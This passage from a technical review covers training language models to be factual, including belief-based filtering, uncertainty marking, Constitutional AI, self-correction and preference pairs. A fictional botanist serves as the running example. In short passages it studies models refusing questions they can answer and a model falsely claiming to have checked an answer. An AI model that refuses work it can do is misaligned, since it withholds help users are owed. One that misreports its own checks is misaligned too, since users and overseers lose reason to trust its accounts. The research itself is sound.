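| Model's own, random filter | 53.4% | 29% | 13 |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5% | 28% | 11 |
| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6% | 29% | 11 |

Training on the model's own randomly filtered text worked about as well as training on Wikipedia, even though most of the model's claims were probably false. Across three models and three subjects, this text did better than true text in six of nine comparisons. Much of the improvement from both kinds of training must have come from shorter answers and more refusals.

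The internal filter gave the best results, although Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims it kept. The external filter kept only supported claims but led to a less accurate model. Refusal rates were similar, so they do not explain this difference, although they did explain the one for Recall Rewrite. The internal filter also did better for the other two models and on the other two subjects (plots of books and films, and medical terms), though in one case by only 0.1 points. The external filter was slightly better on short trivia questions.

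This result separates honesty from truthfulness. Training a model on a claim it believes gives it practice in reporting what it has stored, even if the claim is false, while training it on a true claim it cannot recall gives it practice in making claims without a basis. The first kind of practice seems to have made the model more accurate about new people, despite the errors in the training text. But it doesn't correct false beliefs, so a model that believes Varnholt was born in Vienna would be trained to keep saying so.

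The probe may not show what the model "believes". Newman and colleagues trained it on labels from Wikipedia, so it learned which patterns of activity go with true claims, but the model may not use those patterns when it answers (section 6). The probe was also unreliable for one model, Llama 2, where it rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies.

The internal filter also tended to keep vague claims and drop specific ones. About the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it kept the claim that he was born in Germany but not that he became a professor at Halle. The trained Mistral model could write sentences that were honest and counted as accurate but gave the reader no useful information, such as that the physicist Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work". Part of the advantage over the external filter may therefore come from making safer statements rather than from reporting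 beliefs more faithfully.

Wikipedia claims that passed the internal filter did worse than the model's own claims that passed it, possibly because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. A probe can accept a true claim that the model would never produce, whereas the model has already produced every claim in its own text. If this is the reason, a developer should test for recall, as Recall Rewrite does, as well as recognition.

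Some of what the models learned carried over to other kinds of text. After training on plots with the internal filter, Mistral's share of supported claims in biographies rose from 29.6% to 68.6%. It also refused 45% of the requests and wrote much shorter answers. Since it had trained on no biographies, the rise must reflect a change in how the model answers rather than new facts about the people in the test.

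### Marking what the model does not know

Deletion hides the gap in a model's knowledge from the user. Training can instead keep the question and use a target that says the model is unsure. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the pre-trained model answer every training question once, then fine-tunes it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. A variant replaces the correct answer with an expression of uncertainty where the model was wrong.

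The main version still trains the model on facts it does not know, so if the forgetting view is right, it should damage the model's stored facts. Replacing the answer avoids this, and Gekhman and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on the questions a model still answered after such training (section 3).

After R-Tuning, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model refused 97% of questions with false premises, compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning, but a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test. On answerable questions, Zhang, Diao and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The results were mixed. On subjects in one dataset that were absent from training, average precision fell from 78.1 to 74.6 for the seven-billion-parameter model but rose from 64.1 to 77.3 for a larger one.

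A model may know some claims in a long answer and not others, so the uncertain ones need to be marked individually. Wu and colleagues do this in a second version of UNIT, which leaves the human answer intact and adds a list of the claims the model is uncertain about. The answers remained about as helpful as after ordinary training, but the lists were only slightly better than chance at separating false claims from true ones. The models' accuracy, averaged over the true group and the false group, was 50.5% to 54.7%, where chance would give 50%.

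Most of the models were better at listing claims with high uncertainty scores, at about 59% to 72% on the same kind of measure. The exception, a model trained on very few such lists, scored only 51% to 53%. So the others had learned to report the uncertainty that UNIT measures, but that uncertainty was a poor guide to error. Even the best possible cut-off on the scores would have reached only about 62% at detecting errors. The lists may give a fairly honest account of the model's confidence without helping the user much.

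Meta also used marking with a large model, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the procedure, which follows the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Llama 3 writes a factual question about a passage of text, answers it several times, and checks the answers against the passage and for how informative they are. When the answers are consistently informative but wrong, it writes a refusal, which becomes the training target.

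This rule covers both guesses and sincere mistakes, such as a model's settled belief that Varnholt was born in Vienna. Learning to decline when it is sincerely mistaken makes the model more truthful, but its original answer was already honest (section 1).

### Too many refusals and outdated labels

A model that learns to say "I don't know" may also say it about things it knows. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that labelling questions by whether the original model answered them correctly reduced accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. This is a loss of honesty in the opposite direction, since the model denies knowledge it has.

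Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of conflict in the labels. The first is between similar questions. If a model is right about Varnholt's birthplace in six of ten attempts and about another botanist's in four, a 50% threshold labels the first question with an answer and the second with "I don't know". If the model represents the two questions almost identically, it cannot learn to treat them differently and may refuse both.

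The second conflict develops during training. A developer labels the questions according to what the original model can answer, but fine-tuning changes that. For example, the model may begin to retrieve Varnholt's birthplace more reliably just from practice with the question format. Training on the old label then teaches it to say "I don't know" about a fact it can now recall.

To see how common such changes are, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the right option then rose on 69% of the multiple-choice exam questions where that probability had been below 50%. Many of these increases may have been too small to change the answer, so the share of labels that were out of date may be lower than 69%.

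Their remedy uses this short run as a trial. They exclude questions from the "I don't know" set if the model improved on them during the trial. From the rest, they choose the questions that the model answered wrong with the least certainty. For the set with ordinary answers, they choose the questions it answered right with the most certainty. Then they train the original model on the new data. They report fewer unnecessary refusals and better overall performance.

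Recall Rewrite could have the same problem, because it also tests the model only before fine-tuning. Repeating the recall test after a short rehearsal would show how many of the deleted claims the model could now recall, and whether any claims that passed the first test had become unreliable.

When a model can look things up, the questions it can answer depend on the documents it has. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore uses a refusal as the training target only if the model cannot answer with those documents. Labels based on the model's memory alone would teach it to decline questions whose answers are in its documents.

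Later training can also upset the balance between answering and declining. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares teaching a model to decline questions it doesn't know the answer to before teaching it to decline harmful requests with doing the reverse. Starting with harmful requests substantially reduced the model's general abilities and the accuracy of its answers, while the other order preserved both and the model still learned both kinds of refusal.

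## Do revised answers stay within what the model knows?

Developers can revise a model's own draft instead of fitting a human answer to the model's knowledge. The revised answer is often worded much like the draft, but whether it stays within the model's knowledge depends on who revises it. An outside editor can add facts that the model never had. A model revising its own draft can use only what it has stored, though it may still replace one guess with another.

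### Revising an answer by a written rule

The best-known method of training on self-revisions comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without people having to label harmful answers. In place of labels they wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. The supervised stage works as follows:

1. A model that has learned to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack.
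2. An instruction based on a randomly chosen principle tells the model to point out what is harmful in its answer. The model writes a critique, in this case that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision with other principles, which gives four revisions per prompt.
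5. The developers pair each revision with the original prompt and leave out the draft, the critique and the instructions. They then fine-tune a pre-trained model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the wifi example, the revision removes the claim about the app and adds one about the legal risk. The instruction mentions illegality in general, but the model itself had to supply the claim that hacking wifi may be illegal. A principle of this kind gives the model a norm to follow but no new facts about the subject, so it could not provide a missing fact such as the date Ilse Varnholt died.

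A principle can still change how confidently the model states a guess. The model could revise "perhaps in 1918" to "in 1918" under a principle that favors a reassuring tone, or add the "perhaps" under one that favors admitting uncertainty.

Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference. Inaccurate criticism matters more for facts, because it may lead a model to replace a correct date with a false one, which is worse than needlessly deleting a harmless sentence.

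### Context distillation

Leaving out the instructions in the last step makes this method similar to context distillation, in which a model answers questions with extra text in view and then trains on the answers without that text. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used it with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model answered questions with a constitution among its instructions. They kept the answers that followed the constitution and trained the model on the questions and answers alone. If $c$ is the constitution and $\pi_0$ the model before training, then

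$$y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training with a teacher that sees a worked solution (section 4) has the same structure, but the hidden text is different for every problem. A constitution is the same for every question, so Gao's average from section 2 has only one term:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x) = P(y \mid x, c).$$

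The model therefore doesn't have to guess any missing facts. It can learn the rule once and apply it to new questions, which it could not do with a list of birthplaces. Constitutional AI is slightly more complicated, because the principle, draft and critique vary between examples. But there are only 16 principles, and the model wrote the drafts and critiques itself.

### Does training on a constitution make a model more honest?

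Bai and colleagues' results do not show whether revised answers stay within what the model knows. In their main comparisons, crowdworkers judged the trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness. Honesty came up only in a separate set of 438 comparisons, which tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers.

Khursheed and colleagues did measure it. Their constitution had five rules, including honesty. Training had three stages: documents describing the rules, context distillation, and reinforcement learning in which a Claude model judged whether answers followed the constitution. Lying on the factual questions in MASK (section 1) fell after the first two stages but returned almost to its original level after the third.

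The early fall suggests that training a model on its own rule-guided answers can make it more honest under pressure, though the documents may also have contributed. The later rise may have occurred because the judge could compare an answer with the constitution but not with what the model believed. MASK does not count guessing as lying, so the result provides little evidence about guessing.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models to adopt a range of personas, including a candid assistant that tells hard truths. A short constitution defined each persona. A separate model was given the constitution and wrote the preferred answers. The small models later trained on their own descriptions of their character and on conversations with themselves.

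On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the candid persona lowered Qwen 2.5's score from 54.7% to 47.9% and Llama 3.1's from 45.9% to 42.9%. Gemma 3's score barely changed. Maiya and colleagues treat the test as a measure of capability and report notable losses only for a deliberately malicious persona, but Qwen's drop is more than five times the standard error of either score. A gentle, loving persona lowered Qwen's score about as much, so the instruction to be candid probably didn't cause the drop, though it didn't make the model more truthful either.

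### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Self-revision can remove false claims only if the model can identify them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by asking models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In a second version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched.

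| Model and test | First answer correct | After two rounds of review | When a program stopped at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, facts from memory | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The last row is the closest to the question about Varnholt, although that test had only 100 questions. GPT-4 found ten more right answers when it was told to keep trying, but lost six when it had to decide for itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their answers were correct. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

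The program's only feedback to the model was whether to continue, but that was still outside information. A developer who uses known answers to select successful revisions is therefore relying on more than the model's knowledge, even if the model wrote every word.

Comparing several independent attempts worked better than criticising one. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with a single answer and 88.2% when the answer was chosen by a vote among nine attempts. When three copies of the model debated one another, also producing nine answers, they reached 83.0%. Most tests for whether a model knows a claim rely on agreement between attempts (section 7). If a model gives Varnholt a different year of death each time, the disagreement shows that it is guessing, which a review of one draft may miss.

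Huang and colleagues also showed why some earlier reports of successful self-correction were too optimistic. In one writing task with set requirements, reviewing the first draft raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review instructions described the task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model's first draft scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1. The original review had helped because its instructions told the model more about what was wanted, as a constitution also does.

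### Training a model on its past corrections

Developers could try to teach a model to correct its own answers by fine-tuning it on successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked poorly. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice each and built several training sets from the results.

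| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
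| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. A model trained only on successful corrections had never seen a right answer left unchanged, so it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of unchanged right answers made the models cautious about revising, and one stopped changing its answers altogether. The models had mostly learned to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no edits.

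The second problem was that, during training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts but worse at correcting its new ones. Stored corrections become off-policy even when the model wrote them, because training changes the errors it makes.

Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This prevents it from simply moving all the improvement into the first attempt. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

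$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Correcting a mistake earns an extra $\alpha$, spoiling a right answer costs $\alpha$, and leaving the result unchanged earns no bonus.

SCoRe gave the best results in the table, but most of its improvement over the untrained model's second attempt came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe also needed a program to check the answers during training. A model can find a slip in a mathematics problem by working through it again, but it cannot work out where Varnholt was born. For a question like that, the best revision is often to withdraw the guess, and SCoRe's reward gave no credit for doing so.

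Newer models seem better at correcting themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open models. The models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often recovered within the same answer, sometimes by openly acknowledging the mistake. Huang and colleagues' results come from 2023 models, so they should not be taken as a fixed limit. But an inserted error may be easier to notice than one the model made itself, because the model might never have written it. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar difference between stored mistakes and fresh ones.

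### Claiming to have checked

A revision can also misstate how it was produced. Suppose an editor looks up Varnholt's dates and changes the draft to "I checked the records, and she died in 1931." Or suppose the model, when told to verify its answer, adds "I have double-checked the date" without consulting anything. If sentences like these remain in the training targets, the model can learn that good answers include claiming to have checked, whether or not it did.

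A test for known claims could easily miss this problem, because it would cover facts about Varnholt and not what the model did. A user would also be more likely to rely on a guess if the model claimed to have verified it.

Material from hidden steps can end up in answers. Bai and colleagues' model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, so they showed it examples of both. Student models have referred to a solution that only their teacher saw (section 4). Developers can reduce the risk by removing from revised answers any mention of a check that the model could not make when deployed.

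### Deleting, softening and inserting

The number of words an outside editor changes is a poor guide to whether an edit is safe, because edits differ in how they affect a draft's knowledge distance. Deleting a hundred-word paragraph of invented details about Varnholt's childhood changes the answer a great deal but adds no unknown facts. But adding just "in the Faroes" after "Varnholt studied mosses" introduces a fact that the model cannot recall.

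Softening keeps a claim but states it less confidently, as in "she may have died in 1918". This makes the target more honest if the model is uncertain about the claim. But an editor might hedge a date because historians dispute it, even though the model recalls it consistently. Training on that hedge could teach the model to sound less sure than it is.

Correcting a date, as the editor in section 1 did, deletes a guess and inserts a fact the model doesn't know. For the model, the corrected sentence may be much like the original, since both state a year without hedging.

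### Deleting unsupported claims

Evidence Rewrite, the method from Becker and colleagues described in section 1, removes unsupported claims from a model's drafts. For factual questions, Qwen 3 4B writes an answer and then adds detail. GPT-4o mini splits the longer answer into claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported ones. If too few claims remain, GPT-4o mini writes a refusal. The method keeps the human answers to other questions.

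The table compares this with training on unchanged human answers and on the model's unchecked drafts. WildHalu is a test covering 500 subjects in areas such as computing, finance and geography.

| Training answers | FActScore, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share of claims supported, biographies | FActScore, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unchanged | 34.1 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 74.4 |
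| Model's own, unchecked | 33.4 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 74.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite, without the expansion | 36.7 | 2,453 | 37.8% | 76.8 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 78.3 |

Refusals account for much of the gain from Recall Rewrite (section 7), but not for these gains. The Evidence Rewrite model declined only six of the 500 biographies, compared with four for the model trained on human answers. The published totals imply that the Evidence Rewrite model made about 5,000 false claims, compared with 9,000 for the other model. It also made 28% fewer true claims, so a large part of the change came from saying less.

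GPT-4o mini wrote the final text, so the targets were probably less like Qwen's wording than the unchecked drafts. Training on these targets still produced a more accurate model, which is evidence that removing false claims mattered more than keeping Qwen's phrasing.

However, the Evidence Rewrite model did not become better at declining questions it should not answer. Becker and colleagues tested this with UnknownBench, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no answer. The model declined 39% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% for the model trained on human answers. It was also slightly worse on the benchmark's other two sets, which use false premises and made-up nouns.

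One reason may be that checking against Wikipedia can show whether a claim is true, but not whether the model knew it, so lucky guesses stay in the revised answers. For example, the model from section 2 gives Varnholt's birthplace as Graz with 50% probability, Vienna with 30% and Linz with 20%. If these probabilities are calibrated, a sampled guess is right 38% of the time over many similar questions, so the check would keep a town in 38% of the drafts and delete it from the rest.

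A model that fits these edited drafts perfectly will name a town in 38% of its answers. But it cannot tell which of its guesses would have passed the check, so when it names a town, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{0.5^3 + 0.3^3 + 0.2^3}{0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.38} \approx 0.42.$$

False statements about the birthplace fall from 62% of answers to 22%, mostly because the model names a town less often. When it does name one, it is only slightly more likely to be right (42%, up from 38%), and it sounds just as confident as before. The actual results are similar. Compared with training on unchecked drafts, Evidence Rewrite roughly halved the number of false claims in biographies but raised the share of true claims by only about eight points.

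The expansion step may have made the problem worse. A longer draft contains more guesses, so more of them can pass by luck. The version without this step made fewer true claims and had a lower FActScore, but it was better at declining all three kinds of unanswerable question, and it declined 51% of those about invented concepts.

### Comments that a model turns into revisions

Editors can also explain what is wrong and let the model rewrite the answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tried this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family wrote a summary, and a person described its main shortcoming. The model then wrote five new versions and selected the one that seemed to follow the comment best. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected summaries without showing it the comments.

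After training on 5,000 examples, human judges compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

| Training summaries | How often judges preferred the model's summary |
|---|---|
| The model's first versions | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 28.9% |
| Revised by the model after a comment | 31.3% |

The revised summaries did slightly better as training targets than the human ones, even though the human summaries were of higher quality. The difference of 2.4 points is small, given that each figure has a standard error of 1.7. The model assigned higher probability to the revisions, so they were closer to its own text, but training on them moved the model further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. A target close to a model's own text can therefore change the model more than a distant one.

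The comments added little information that the model lacked, because the full post was in the prompt. If the model were answering a question from memory, a comment such as "she died in 1931, not 1918" would insert a fact from the editor, even though the model would write the revised sentence in its own words. This kind of revision also doesn't always follow the comment. The selected summaries addressed the most important criticism only 57% of the time.

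### Corrections that a model can check against an image

Some of the best results from inserted corrections come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these studies, a hallucination is a description that does not match the image.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. The annotators changed only the faulty segments, an average of 2.65 per answer. Each preference pair consisted of an original answer and its corrected version, which differed in little besides the mistakes.

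Yu and colleagues also adapted DPO to give the corrected words more weight. They replaced the log-probability of an answer with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big],$$

where $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, $\gamma$ is 5, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$. If ten of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, those ten carry half of the total weight.

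Human judges found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original model's answers and 55.5% of the final model's. Half of this reduction came from an earlier round of fine-tuning on human answers to questions about images, which lowered the figure to 65.1%. That round did not reduce the share of answers with invented objects, which fell from 34.3% to 21.9% after training on the corrections. The special weighting added little, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5% overall and 21.9% for invented objects.

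Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that such corrections are hard to learn from when the original model would almost never have written them. They had GPT-4V make minimal corrections to answers from LLaVA-1.5. Before preference training, they fine-tuned LLaVA on the corrected answers together with reference answers from an existing dataset. The table shows results with 4,800 examples. Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

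| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B model | Coverage, 7B model | Hallucination rate, 13B model | Coverage, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

The second row is the most relevant to inserted facts. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with outside corrections, the models hallucinated less and described slightly more, which suggests that inserted content doesn't always teach a model to guess. Preference training reduced hallucinations further but made the models leave out more, and Yang and colleagues describe the resulting models as slightly conservative.

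These corrections probably helped because the model had the image too. If an editor changes "two dogs" to "one dog", the model can learn to rely more on what the image shows, and that habit will also work on the next image. This fits the rule from robotics in section 4, since the model can observe what the editor saw. A correction to Varnholt's year of death doesn't teach a similar habit if the model has stored nothing about the date.

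The paper's subtitle is "On-Policy Data Hold the Key", but Yang and colleagues define on-policy more broadly than usual. They count an answer as on-policy if the model assigns it more than some small probability, whoever wrote it. The first round of fine-tuning makes the corrections on-policy in this sense by raising their probability. A developer could do the same with "Varnholt died in 1931", and the model might then recall the date. But that would be ordinary training on an unknown fact, with the risks described in sections 2 and 3, and it would not teach the model when other obscure botanists died.

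## Do preference pairs need to come from the model's own samples?

The corrections in section 8 worked well as preferred answers because the model could check them against an image. When a model has to recall facts, training it to prefer a better-informed answer over its own can do much more harm than SFT on that answer alone. The evidence suggests that preference pairs do not always need to come from the model's own samples, but that the preferred answer should contain few claims the model could not have recalled.

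### The same biographies as targets and as pairs

Lin and colleagues ran the clearest early test in *FLAME*, though section 1 described only the supervised half. They had the pre-trained Llama 2 7B model write ten biographies of each of about 500 people from memory, and ten more with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then trained two models with SFT, one on the from-memory biographies and the other on the Wikipedia-based ones. They trained two more on preference pairs with DPO (section 1). For the first, a fact-checking program scored the from-memory biographies, and the more accurate of any two became the preferred answer. For the second, the preferred answer was always a Wikipedia-based biography and the rejected answer a from-memory one.

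All four models then wrote about 183 other people without looking anything up.

| Training | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with passages to read | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on from-memory biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on looked-up biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Pairs, both from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
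| Pairs, looked-up preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The two SFT models differ by 2.2 points, or about two false claims per biography. With 183 people and no published margin of error, that difference could be partly chance. The two models trained on pairs differ by 18.1 points. The one that learned to prefer looked-up biographies made 14 more false claims and fewer true claims per biography than the other.

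The trained model also made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the untrained model. It probably did not copy this from the preferred answers, because the untrained model made slightly fewer claims with passages to read (about 35) than without them (about 36).

The two sets of pairs differed in more than the source of the preferred answer. In one set, the preferred biography was always the more accurate one. In the other, it was always the looked-up one, even if it contained more errors. As with SFT (section 4), we cannot tell from the result which of the three distances caused the damage.

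### The full method at 70 billion parameters

Lin and colleagues next trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions. Every preference pair came from the model's own samples. For some pairs, the model judged which answer was more helpful, and for others, a fact-checking program chose the more accurate answer. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers on general tasks to those of the model in the second row.

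| Training | FActScore, biographies | True claims | False claims | Preferred on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Then pairs for helpfulness | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Then pairs for accuracy | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Then both kinds of pair | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| SFT with own answers to factual questions | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
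| Then pairs for helpfulness | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 50.4% |
| Then both kinds of pair | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

The full method (last row) scored 5.6 points higher than the standard one (second row) and was about as helpful. But its preference stage did not make the biographies more accurate than SFT alone had. Training on the helpfulness pairs added eight or nine false claims per biography, and training on the accuracy pairs only partly offset this. On two other sets of factual questions, the full method did score higher than its SFT stage alone, rising from 41.4 to 48.7 and from 54.2 to 58.9.

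The supervised half of the method has not held up well. Becker and colleagues found in 2026 that replacing human answers with the model's own did not beat standard SFT on biographies (section 7). On WildHalu, 73.0% of claims had support, compared with 76.6% after standard SFT. Their four-billion-parameter model's own answers contained many errors. The seven-billion-parameter Llama model also became slightly less accurate after SFT on its own biographies. Becker and colleagues did not test the preference stage, so their result is not evidence against own-sample pairs.

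### What a pair changes

The gradient of the DPO loss helps to explain why looked-up biographies did more harm in pairs than as SFT targets. As in section 1, let $g(y)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, and let $\Delta = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

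The term in square brackets sets the direction of the step, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and the factor in front sets its size. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so $1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is one half for every pair, however improbable the preferred answer is.

*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, argues that the update vanishes when the reference model would almost never write the preferred answer. This cannot be right at the start of training, when the factor that scales the update does not depend on the answer's probability. The claim also does not fit the results for the looked-up pairs, which changed the Llama model more than any other training in the experiment.

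However, an update can become very small long before the model would write the preferred answer, because $\Delta$ measures only how much the probabilities have changed. Suppose a looked-up biography starts with a log-probability of −200, the model's own biography starts with −100, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used for the 70-billion-parameter model. If training raises the first by 20 and lowers the second by 20, $\Delta$ is 40 and the factor drops from 0.5 to 0.018. Training on this pair has then almost stopped, yet the model's own biography is still about $10^{26}$ times as probable as the looked-up one. The model has not learned to write the looked-up biography, but it may have learned features that many such biographies share.

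Two pairs about Ilse Varnholt show what those habits could be.

| Kind of pair | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both from memory | "Varnholt studied mosses and died in 1918." | "Varnholt studied mosses, taught in Vienna and died in 1924." |
| Looked-up preferred | "Varnholt studied mosses, collected plants in the Faroe Islands, taught in Uppsala and died in 1931." | "Varnholt studied mosses and died in 1918." |

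Both answers in each pair begin with the same words, and the gradients for those words cancel exactly, so only the differences affect the model. In the first pair, the fact-checker preferred the answer with one guess to the answer with two. From this, the model can learn to guess less about the next botanist. In the second pair, the preferred answer has three facts that the model cannot recall. The model cannot use them to work out where the next botanist taught, but it can still learn to name a university.

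SFT on the looked-up biography would also reinforce the claim about mosses, which the model already knows. In the pair, that claim cancels out and the unknown facts remain. Training on the pair also makes the model's own answer less probable, which SFT does only indirectly. This would explain why the SFT models differ little from each other, while the models trained on pairs differ a lot. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and Lin and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the harm more generally to the unfamiliar information in the looked-up biographies.

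The size of the gradient on each token supports the same conclusion. When training raises or lowers a token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.05 for "mosses" if the model gives it a probability of 95%, and 0.999 for "Faroe" at 0.1%. Training on pairs of answers written from memory therefore mostly affects the model's guesses, while training on pairs of looked-up answers mostly affects facts it didn't know.

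### Ranking answers by the model's own confidence

Even when a model writes both answers, the label can add outside information. For example, a fact-checker's preference for "1931" over "1918" gives the model new information about Varnholt. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to avoid this, and also introduced the method of ranking sampled answers with FActScore that *FLAME* later used.

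They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people and ranked them in two ways. One was FActScore. The other used no reference source:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a biography into single claims and turns each into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. The model answers each question 20 times. The share of answers in the largest matching group becomes the claim's confidence score, much as in Nakkiran and colleagues' test (section 2).
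3. The biography with the higher average confidence becomes the preferred answer.

Tian and colleagues then tested the trained models on 59 other people. They repeated the experiment with questions about medical conditions.

| Training | Llama 1, biographies | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 1, medicine | Llama 2, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8% | 70.1% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Pairs ranked by FActScore | 81.2% | 89.5% | 70.7% | 78.3% |
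| Pairs ranked by confidence | 78.3% | 84.6% | 64.2% | 70.4% |

The figures are shares of claims that were correct. On biographies, ranking by confidence gave at least three quarters of the improvement that ranking by FActScore did. Ranking by confidence used no fact-checker, so most of the improvement must be possible without new facts. The model could improve by stating what it recalled consistently and leaving out the rest. The claim counts for Llama 1 support this. Pairs ranked by confidence cut false claims from 12.2 to 2.9 per biography, but also cut true ones from 13.8 to 10.6. Pairs ranked by FActScore raised true claims slightly, to 14.8.

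In medicine, ranking by confidence gave less than half of the improvement. Confidence may be a poorer guide there, perhaps because the model is confident in more of its wrong answers.

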